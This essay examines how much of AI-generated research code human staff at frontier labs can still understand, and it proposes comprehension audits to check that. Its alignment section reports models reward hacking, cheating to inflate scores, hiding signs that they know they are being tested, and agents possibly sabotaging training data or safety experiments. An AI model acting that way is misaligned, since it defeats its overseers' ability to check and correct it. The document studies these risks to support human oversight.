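Nobody knows what share of their code Anthropic's engineers understood in 2024. If it was 80%, and they can still take in only as much code as they could then, they would understand 10% of new code at 8 times the 2024 output, the company's figure for the second quarter of 2026. At 45 times, the third-quarter figure, they would understand less than 2%. Dividing the 80% by a twofold speedup in progress would instead give 40%. These percentages are illustrations, but they show how much the estimate changes with the choice of divisor, and so why it matters to use the right one.

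Hiring wouldn't raise the share much, because the figures of 8 and 45 are per engineer, and a new engineer adds code as well as reading time. AI help with reading might raise it a lot. If a model's explanations let people understand four times as much code in an hour, the share at 8 times the output would be 40%. The open-source data suggest that R has stayed close to 1 so far, since the number of review comments on each contributor's work has grown little, but comments don't capture what people learn by asking a model.

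The formula also assumes that people were already taking in as much as they could. A team that didn't read 20% of its code in 2024 because it was trivial may have had time to spare, in which case the share it understands would start to fall later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside estimate of the speedup comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was done. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on it. They interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*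 that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

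The public evidence is mainly a single score, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

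METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra progress beyond the old pace, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.8 times that pace. Models were not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that they might soon.

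Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

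Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

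The true speedup could be well below or above 2. Even a figure of 3 would be far smaller than the growth in code.

### Why output has grown more than progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to how much extra labour it requires. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on the quality of its training methods and the amount of compute used to train it. Since growth in compute didn't speed up, the methods must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times as fast, to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder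 to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need about a tenfold boost to keep up the faster pace.

Kwa's estimate starts from the amount of code instead. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, 8 times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. To convert this into a speedup of research as a whole, he raises it to the power of 0.55, an exponent for labour that he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and 2.83^0.55 is about 1.8. The same steps applied to 45 times as much code give a researcher boost of 6.7 and an overall speedup of about 2.8. That speedup is near the top of METR's range, so perhaps much of the additional code contributed little to research.

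In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The table shows what share of new work people would understand at each of these multipliers, if the old share was 80% and reading capacity hasn't changed.

| Measure | Multiplier | Share of new work understood |
|---|---|---|
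| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | 45 | 1.8% |
| Staff's own estimate of their speed, October 2026 | 12 | 7% |
| Labour boost, as Cotra infers it | 10 | 8% |
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 10% |
| Researcher output, as Kwa infers it | 2.8 | 29% |
| Pace of model improvement | 2 | 40% |

Cotra infers the boost of 10 from the pace of progress, so it is an estimate of the value of the extra work, not of how much of it anyone reads. Cotra compares the boost to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. If that were literally true, their capacity to read would have grown as much as their output, and people would still understand 80% of the research.

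Some of the extra code hardly needs understanding. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. At Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, 8 times as many lines would do only 4.4 times as much work, and the share in the table would rise from 10% to 18%. A company also loses little if nobody studies the code for tools that its staff would never have written by hand. Kwa describes such tools at METR, including a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other.

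People's understanding of new code seems to have fallen before AI doubled the pace of progress. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic reached 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If people could read only as much code as before, they would have understood 32% of new code in the first of those quarters and 14% in the second. In April 2026, Anthropic still described the speedup due to AI as "well short" of a sustained doubling.

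The formula assumes that people keep reading at the same rate and fall behind. But a company can hold work back until someone has reviewed it, or let more of it through unread, and people can return to the unread work later.

### If people review everything

When a company insists on full review, the share stays up and the review limits how fast the company can go. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the size of this limit. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

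*overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)*

Suppose engineers used to spend 20% of their time on review, and AI makes the other 80% of their work 20 times as fast. The overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2. Even if the other work took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed 5, because the engineers would then be reviewing all week.

With 45 times as much code, reviewing every line as carefully as before would take 45 × 0.2 = 9 working weeks every week. With 8 times as much code, it would take 1.6. On these assumptions, Anthropic had already passed the limit by the second quarter of 2026.

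Engineers could still fully review its output if review used to take very little time. To review 8 times as much code at the same speed, they must have been spending less than an eighth of the week on review. For 45 times as much, they must have been spending less than about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week, which seems too little for engineers who carefully read each other's work. AI could speed up review, but if review used to take 20% of the week, it would have to become at least nine times as fast, at the same depth, to cover 45 times as much code. At nine times the speed, it would still fill the engineers' whole week.

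People might still be able to review everything if progress doubled. If doubling the pace took only twice as much code, they could review all of it in 40% of the week. But companies seem to need, or at least want, much more output than that. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Most research ideas fail, so the amount of work can grow much more than the number of improvements.

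Reports that human review is already a constraint at Anthropic fit this case, and so does the stable rate of review in open-source projects. However, the drop in comments per line suggests that reviewers in those projects may still be following the rule that code gets reviewed, but reviewing it less thoroughly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, METR doesn't expect human review to slow Anthropic much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR dealt with review.

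### If companies relax review

A company that reaches the limit can change its rules. Suppose it has required a person to read every change, and then exempts the 60% that a classifier rates as low-risk. The share that people read falls immediately from 100% to 40%, although output hasn't changed. The engineers then use the free hours to direct more agents, and output rises over the following weeks. Here the loss of understanding comes before the speedup and helps to cause it.

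After the drop, the share would stay at 40% until the rules changed again, as long as people still read all of the riskier changes. It would therefore fall in steps. New habits could also cause sudden drops, especially if many people begin to trust a better model in the same month. The OpenAI researcher roon estimated in model generations how long ago people there still read the code.

Anthropic's practices fit this case well. It aims for human review "where it matters", and the Claude Code team lets some low-risk changes through without human approval. Anthropic hasn't published the share of changes that a person reads, so neither fact shows how far that share fell or when.

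The open-source data show a gradual decline in comments per line instead of sudden drops. This is only weak evidence against the staircase pattern, because the study pooled more than a thousand projects. If comments dropped suddenly in each project but in different months, the pooled figure would still decline smoothly.

Kwa notes that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers will no longer have time to read any code, which could also make it more bloated. Reviewers who have to read a thousand lines have a reason to ask for three hundred, and they lose that reason when they stop reading the code.

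### If people catch up later

People may approve work today and learn how it works in a few months, when they have to build on it or repair it. Suppose that they come to understand every piece of work after a fixed delay *d*, while the total amount of work doubles every *T*. What they understand today is then everything that existed *d* ago:

*share understood = 2^(−d/T)*

| Delay | Total output doubles every | Share understood |
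|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 71% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 25% |

In this case, the share of research that people understand depends on how fast output grows, not on how large it has become. The share stays at 50% as long as output keeps doubling every three months, and falls only if growth gets faster. If the company paused development and produced nothing new, people would understand everything three months later.

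But if output doubles every three months, people can keep the delay fixed only if the amount they learn each month doubles every three months too, which requires either many more people or much better AI help. Otherwise the delay grows, and the share of research they understand falls even when growth is steady.

Anthropic's recent growth would make catching up very hard. Kwa's figures imply that code per person doubled about every three and a half months between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The daily number of changes to the company's main codebase grew about twelvefold between May and September, doubling roughly every five weeks. If the total amount of work also doubled every five weeks, people who were three months behind would understand about 16% of it. The real share would be higher, because the total would take time to start growing as fast as the daily rate.

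There is little sign that people at these companies routinely go back and study agents' work. They learn about parts that break or need changing, and even this may happen less often because agents do most of the repairs.

### If old work hides the loss

The share of all work that people understand can stay high for some time after they have stopped following most new work. Suppose a team has twenty quarters of past work, produced at a constant rate, and understands 80% of it. Each quarter, the team can come to understand new work equal to 80% of the output of one past quarter. The table applies Anthropic's multipliers for code per person to this team.

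| Quarter | Output, relative to an old quarter | Share of new work understood | Share of all work understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.5 | 32% | 75% |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 14% | 62% |
| Second of 2026 | 8 | 10% | 51% |
| Third of 2026 | 45 | 2% | 24% |

At the end of 2025, the team understands less than a third of its new work but three quarters of all its work. If a manager asked the staff whether they knew the codebase, most could honestly say yes. The share of all work they understand doesn't fall below half until the third quarter of 2026. By then, they have not understood most of the new work for a year.

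This leaves out forgetting, which would make the total fall sooner, and deleted code, which could raise or lower it. It also leaves out hiring. A company that has grown a lot produces more new work relative to its old work, so the loss would show up in the total sooner.

The old work may include the parts that matter most, such as the basic training software. People who know those parts well can judge many of the changes agents make to them, so the loss of understanding may do little harm at first. They lose this advantage once agents have rewritten those parts. At Anthropic that could happen quickly, because a month at the September pace brings about as many changes as a year at the May pace.

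### Open-ended research as a bottleneck

Agents are much better at carrying out a defined task than at deciding what is worth doing, which gives people a reason to stay involved. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave frontier agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agents had six days to write a paper and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

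The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of tests on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

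Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and colleagues say that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, and that they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of what models can do and includes more open-ended tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

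If this weakness lasts, Amdahl's law applies to research as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues argue that where many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that suit AI would speed up overall progress only slightly. If those parts made up half of the work, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of just under 2. Kapoor and colleagues don't know whether rapid progress requires open-ended research, and they accept that AI is already making narrow, checkable work such as efficiency improvements much faster.

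AI's weakness at deciding what to do next in research may not last. Anthropic studied 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so the models aren't necessarily better than researchers in general. The increase is more informative, though it comes from one company's models judging each other.

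While agents still lack this judgement, people have to decide which directions to pursue and which results to believe. They can't do that well without understanding the main experiments, so this bottleneck should help maintain the share of major decisions and findings that people understand. It does much less to maintain their understanding of the code and the smaller choices behind those findings. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people will spend most of their time setting direction, and each will steer far more work than before. People would then stay involved while M, the amount of work per person, keeps rising.

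If a shortage of computing power made experiments wait weeks for chips, researchers might have time to study each one more closely. Agents might fill that time by writing even more code and proposals, unless the shortage also limited how many agents the company could run. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling from extra labour alone rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but that such limits could still appear later.

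### Data that would tell the cases apart

More than one of these cases can be true at the same company. It might review all changes to its security code, let most other code through unread, and still have a large stock of old work that people understand.

| Case | What happens to the share of new work people understand | Timing compared with the speedup | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | Stays about the same | Review limits the speedup | Length of the review queue, and human hours per 1,000 lines |
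| Companies relax review | Drops suddenly when rules or habits change | Before it | Weekly share of changes that a person reads, with dates of new rules and models |
| People catch up later | Starts low, then rises as the work ages | Falls when growth gets faster | How well people can explain the same work after a week and after three months |
| Old work hides the loss | Falls while the share of all work stays high | The overall loss shows up after it | Separate results for old and new work |

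At Anthropic, the public evidence best fits relaxed review, with a stock of older work making the loss of understanding less obvious. The company merges so much code that full review at the old depth looks unlikely. In open source, the evidence best fits the simple formula, with reviewers spreading about the same attention over more code. There is the least evidence that people catch up later, though hardly anyone has looked for it.

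A company could collect most of the missing data from records it already has. Its code systems log when each change was proposed, when a person opened it and who approved it. A long queue of changes awaiting review would suggest that review was limiting output. If the queue stayed short while output rose tenfold and review hours didn't change, people would be reviewing less carefully or skipping changes.

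## What people must understand to check alignment, and how to test whether they do

A model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, including when it has reason to think nobody is checking. People can check this by testing how the finished model behaves or by examining the research that produced it. When they understand less of the research, the second check gets weaker. They also know less about how far to trust the tests, because agents now write much of the test code too.

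### How flaws get into a model

If reward code gives a model full marks for saying its tests passed, without checking that they did, the model learns to say so whether or not they did. An engineer can fix the code in a minute, but that doesn't remove the habit from the model. The company then has to retrain the model or try to train the habit away, and it may not know which other tasks the habit has spread to.

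Some flaws also remove the evidence that would reveal them. Penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating may only teach it to stop writing about cheating, so people who find nothing suspicious in its reasoning can't tell whether it still cheats. This makes the error in Anthropic's reward code more worrying than an ordinary bug, even if it did little harm.

Redwood Research describes two other exposures at Anthropic, one from a technical error near the end of training Claude Opus 4.6 and one from a miscommunication over Claude Opus 4. It argues that the company should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier technical error. The larger error was discovered only later. People had fixed one route by which reasoning reached the reward code, but they didn't understand the process well enough to find the other.

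A flawed evaluation can stop people from finding out what a model is like, even though it doesn't change the model. For example, a test of honesty might leave out transcripts that are too long for the grader, and those could be the ones in which the model ran into trouble and had the most reason to lie.

Agents might also introduce flaws on purpose. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents could put dangerous goals into synthetic training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when grading other models. Accidental flaws and sabotage would occur in the same parts of the work, so people who understand those parts have some chance of catching both. Sabotage would be harder to catch, because the agent would try to make it look ordinary.

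Most research mistakes only make a model slightly worse at something, and people notice and fix them. People also made serious mistakes when they wrote all the code themselves. Losing track of the research matters most for the few flaws that tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal, because people have to catch those before or during training.

### How automation changes the need for oversight

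Automation can widen the oversight gap or narrow it, and Chan and colleagues don't say which effect will be larger. The volume of work, the loss of hands-on expertise, and higher stakes all widen it. If models improve twice as fast and a company releases them as often as before, each new model is twice as big a step, so a mistake in deciding whether to release it could do more harm. Time pressure may also make people careless, and if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions with few checks on them.

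Agents free researchers from routine work, which gives them more time for review. But Chan and colleagues note that companies may use that time to make models more capable instead. The falling rate of comments in open-source projects suggests that reviewers there haven't gained enough time to keep up with the code.

Agents' fuller records help people investigate incidents. They help less with problems that nobody has noticed, unless monitors can find those problems.

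Better agents may make fewer errors per change, but the total number of errors will grow unless the error rate falls as fast as output rises. If agents make a third as many errors per change as people did, and the company merges 8 times as many changes, there will be about 2.7 times as many errors. Reviewers would have to catch more errors than before to keep the number they miss the same.

### Why alignment results are harder to trust unread

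People can often accept a capability result without reading the work behind it. If an agent reports that a new training method makes a model better at programming, people can give the model fresh problems and count how many it solves. Lermen argues that alignment research mostly lacks tests like this. Qualities such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and score, and it isn't settled how a model should behave when the people it answers to disagree.

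An AI agent might report a method that cuts a model's rate of deception on a standard test from 10% to 2%. The score would be the same whether the model had become more honest or had learned to recognise the test. To find out which happened, someone has to know what was in the training data, how closely it resembled the test, and whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

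Models sometimes recognise tests without saying so. According to Anthropic figures collected by Lermen, Claude Mythos Preview said it was being tested in only about 1% of transcripts, but researchers who examined its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When they suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The two percentages come from different methods, but someone who read only what the model wrote would probably have greatly underestimated how often it suspected a test.

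Lermen also says that a model can't fake high performance, which is too strong. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's model card, describes how the same model cheated to inflate its scores on some tests of AI research skill. Some parts of alignment research also have benchmarks. Still, people tend to discover an inflated capability score when they use the model and it can't do the work, whereas ordinary use may not reveal a model that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring.

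This asymmetry also makes it harder to hand the checking over to AI. People would have to establish that an AI reviewer of alignment work is also trustworthy, using the same kind of evidence. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

### Which parts people need to understand

A small legible share may be enough if it includes the work that could make a model unsafe. Suppose a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter, and 50 of them could do so. One group of researchers understands 900 contributions, chosen without regard to risk, so on average it misses 5 of the 50. Another group understands only those 50. The second group is in a better position to check the model, even though its legible share is 5% and the first group's is 90%.

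Clymer and colleagues take this approach. They ask developers to thoroughly understand the "safety-critical details" of how they train, test and safeguard their models by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. They define this as the point at which losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have passed that point. If its staff produced four times as much with AI in March 2026, as the median respondent estimated, losing AI would have cut their output by three quarters.

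The table lists the parts of the work that seem most important to understand.

| Part of the work | What someone should be able to explain | A flaw that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | What the grader receives, what it rewards, and what happens when something is missing | Training rewards false claims or hidden reasoning |
| Training data | Where the data came from, and what agents added or removed | Synthetic examples contain behaviour nobody wants |
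| Evaluations | How an unsafe model could pass | The model recognises the test |
| Permissions and monitors | What agents may do without approval, and which logs the monitor receives | Agents work where no monitor is running |
| Release decisions | Which evidence the decision rests on, and which results people left out | Nobody followed up a worrying result |

But people can't draw up this list correctly without knowing a good deal about the rest of the work. A change to a shared logging tool looks unimportant but could add the chain of thought to the files the grader reads. An engineer who understood every line of the grader would miss this unless she also knew where its input came from.

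If the second group's sorting method finds only 45 of the 50 dangerous contributions, the group misses 5, the same as the first group, but does a twentieth of the reading. That is a strong argument for being selective. But nobody in the group knows about the 5 it missed. The group could look for them by studying a random sample of the work it had classed as unimportant. With 5 dangerous contributions among 955, a sample of 50 would have only about a 23% chance of including one.

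A company can also design its systems so that people need to understand less of the work to check alignment. For example, it could pass everything sent to the reward code through one small program that removes chains of thought. People would then need to understand that program and confirm that nothing reaches the reward code another way, but they wouldn't need to understand every training environment. Restricting what agents can change also reduces how much people need to understand. Both methods seem more reliable than asking people or a classifier to guess how important each change is, though they work only for dangers that someone has thought of.

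The share of all research that people understand is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. More useful measures would be how much of the critical work they understand and how often they find critical work among the rest.

### A minimum level of understanding

Even for the critical parts, people don't need to know everything. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person must understand about AI-assisted work to oversee it meaningfully. This threshold depends on the person's role. For example, a software developer doesn't have to remember a language's syntax but must be able to reason about the program's assumptions and how it can fail.

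A person above the threshold can do three things, and excelling at one doesn't make up for failing at another. She can verify an output by looking for errors and contradictions instead of accepting it because it sounds right. She can reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure. She can also recognise when the work has gone beyond what she or the system can handle, and stop it. For the reward code, this could mean spotting that a grader favours long answers, explaining how a missing document gets its score, and refusing to start training until someone finds out why scores suddenly doubled.

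Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these abilities periodically without AI help, because a person who can explain the work only with an assistant may be stuck when the assistant is wrong. For software, they suggest asking people to diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past incident. If people fall below the threshold, the institution should redesign the work, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone else.

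They also argue that oversight often collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of declining gradually. The evidence for this is thin, since they draw mainly on general research about automation and don't measure where the threshold lies in any job. A gradual loss could also look sudden if people discover it only when something breaks. Either way, it makes sense to test people before something goes wrong.

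Some programmers use a lower standard. Willison reports that Geoffrey Litt told a conference audience to "understand to participate", meaning that they should know the code well enough to keep contributing as they work with an agent. This rule is sensible for building a product but probably too weak for checking alignment, because someone can have good ideas for the next version of a grader without knowing how a model could exploit the current one.

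### How a comprehension audit works

A threshold has little effect unless someone tests whether it is met and acts on the result. Bodkin and colleagues propose a procedure for doing both. Independent auditors with AI expertise would work inside a company for months, follow its research, and select contributions to examine. They might choose one at random, because it is important, or because the records suggest that people paid it little attention.

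The auditors first study the code, the experiments and the history of decisions without telling the people responsible. They then schedule a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use tools, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work.

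Auditors require different depths of understanding for different aspects of the work:

| Required depth | Aspects | A question auditors might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, code behaviour, process | What score does a run get if it stops early? |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Which results looked odd, and what did you do about them? |
| Limited | Inside of the trained network, root causes of its behaviour | None beyond what the field as a whole knows |

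A team passes if at least one of its members can answer adequately on each important aspect. If the gaps are in a less important area or result from a colleague's departure, the team gets a conditional pass and a deadline for closing them. For important systems, the remaining staff would have about two months to learn what the departed colleague knew. A team fails if it has even one critical gap.

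After a failure, the team must pause development of the contribution, and the company can't release or internally use any system that depends on it until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw affected releases. Missing the meeting also puts the contribution on hold. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

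Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, a five-person team has built a program that tests many training configurations and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, someone reviewed every change, and all the tests pass. The team lead explains the design well and says the ranking excludes runs that stop early.

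An auditor asks to see where this happens. The code fills in each score missing from such a run with the median from the completed runs. One of these is a safety score, so a model could rank first with a safety score that was never measured. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. The auditors found the gap only because they followed up on an answer that had sounded right, so a written questionnaire would probably have missed it.

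In the second case, an engineer saw a six-point swing in a benchmark before a release, ran the test again, got a normal result and used that instead. She can list the likely causes but admits she can't justify leaving out the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because she understands what she did and where her reasoning is weak. Bodkin and colleagues separate understanding from good judgement so that people have less reason to hide their mistakes. But because the audits test only understanding, a company could pass every one and still release a model on bad evidence. Someone still has to decide whether they can vouch for the work.

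### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's research. If they choose contributions at random and a fraction *p* of all contributions would fail, each audit has a probability of 1 − *p* of ending without a failure. The probability that *n* audits in a row do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

*chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%, chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The last row of the table extends the calculation by Bodkin and colleagues to rarer failures.

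| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every gap. If they caught only half of the teams that should fail, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17.

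One failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. A company with a 5% failure rate will more often than not have at least one failure in 17 audits. The number of failures is more informative. The chance of three or more in 17 audits is 84% if the failure rate is 25%, but only 5% if the rate is 5%. Even 17 audits with no failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

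Random audits are therefore good at showing that people have widely lost track of their work, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed them for, but bad at finding a single dangerous contribution. If a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including any particular one. Auditors who also want to protect the reward code and evaluations should examine those deliberately and keep a separate random sample to estimate how well people understand the rest.

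### Objections to the audits

No company has tried comprehension audits. The table lists several common worries, Bodkin and colleagues' replies, and the problems that seem to remain.

| Objection | Reply | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors will cram before the meeting | Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this hard | A quick learner with good AI help might manage it in a few days |
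| Companies will blame staff for systems they can't control | The team answers collectively, auditors ban retaliation, and nobody has to explain the network itself | Colleagues will still know whose project stopped a release |
| Auditors will go easy on a company that pays them or gives them access | Outside bodies should certify auditors, and ideally the company shouldn't choose them | There are few qualified auditors and few companies to hire them |
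| Competition will make companies weaken the audits | Public reports would help, and a legal requirement would help more | The audits are voluntary until governments act |

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding consequences. Two auditors would conduct 22 audits over three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They would grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of ratings. If they found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was too easy.

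A company could address this by giving some volunteers an unfamiliar contribution and a few days to study it with AI's help. If auditors couldn't tell the volunteers from the people who did the work, either the test is too easy to cram for, or people can learn about old work much faster than those who worry about comprehension debt assume.

The audits themselves would take little staff time. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and setting up access. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, conducting 90 in a quarter would take roughly eight full-time auditors. The larger burden would fall on researchers, who would have to spend time learning their projects well enough to pass and would get less research done as a result. Like the researchers, auditors may also have more material than they can read. If a contribution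 consists of hundreds of agent runs, they can't read it all in 45 hours and will have to rely on AI to find the parts worth asking about.

The most basic objection is that human understanding may become unnecessary if AI reviewers get better than people at finding flaws. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that people should stay responsible until someone makes a strong safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). Their reply is persuasive for alignment, where the reviewers' own trustworthiness is also in question, but less so for ordinary bugs, which AI reviewers already catch in large numbers, including some that people miss.

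Experiments could settle part of this. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a realistic test environment and recording how often the company's oversight catches the sabotage. If AI reviewers caught far more of it than people did, that would be a good reason to rely more on AI reviewers. But a model told to sabotage research may behave differently from one that does so for its own reasons, so a high detection rate wouldn't prove that the reviewers were good enough.

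OpenAI and Anthropic have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which auditors would need, but neither has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

### Measures to use alongside audits

Several of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose could show where understanding is likely to be weak. One is the time researchers spend on different activities, including reviewing AI output. Software could record this by classifying what is on their screens. Review time would need to be compared with the amount of work produced. If a researcher's weekly review time rises from four hours to six while the amount of work grows eightfold, the time for each piece falls by more than 80%. Staff may also object to the surveillance.

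A second measure is how far AI shapes major decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The people who decide would report whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. This would test the claim that people still make the big decisions. A manager who chooses between two plans that an agent wrote, using the agent's summary of the evidence, has made the decision but may understand little of the evidence and reasoning behind it. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role in their decisions.

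Chan and colleagues also suggest that a company take a random sample of agents' past work and record who reviewed it, which defects emerged later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. This is the most direct measure of the oversight gap, but also the most laborious. It could also mislead, because people tend to review the riskiest changes. Reviewed work might have more defects than unreviewed work even if the reviewers did their job well, so the company would have to compare changes of similar risk.

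A simpler record would list which actions agents may take and what approval each requires. Auditors could use it to find important actions that no person has to approve, although the written rules may be stricter than what people do in practice.

Most of these measures reveal a problem only after it has developed, and none has a threshold at which a company should slow down. Audits would provide one, but only for the few contributions that auditors examine. If teams that spend less time on review also do worse in audits, the company can use review time to decide where to audit next; otherwise, it needs a better warning sign.
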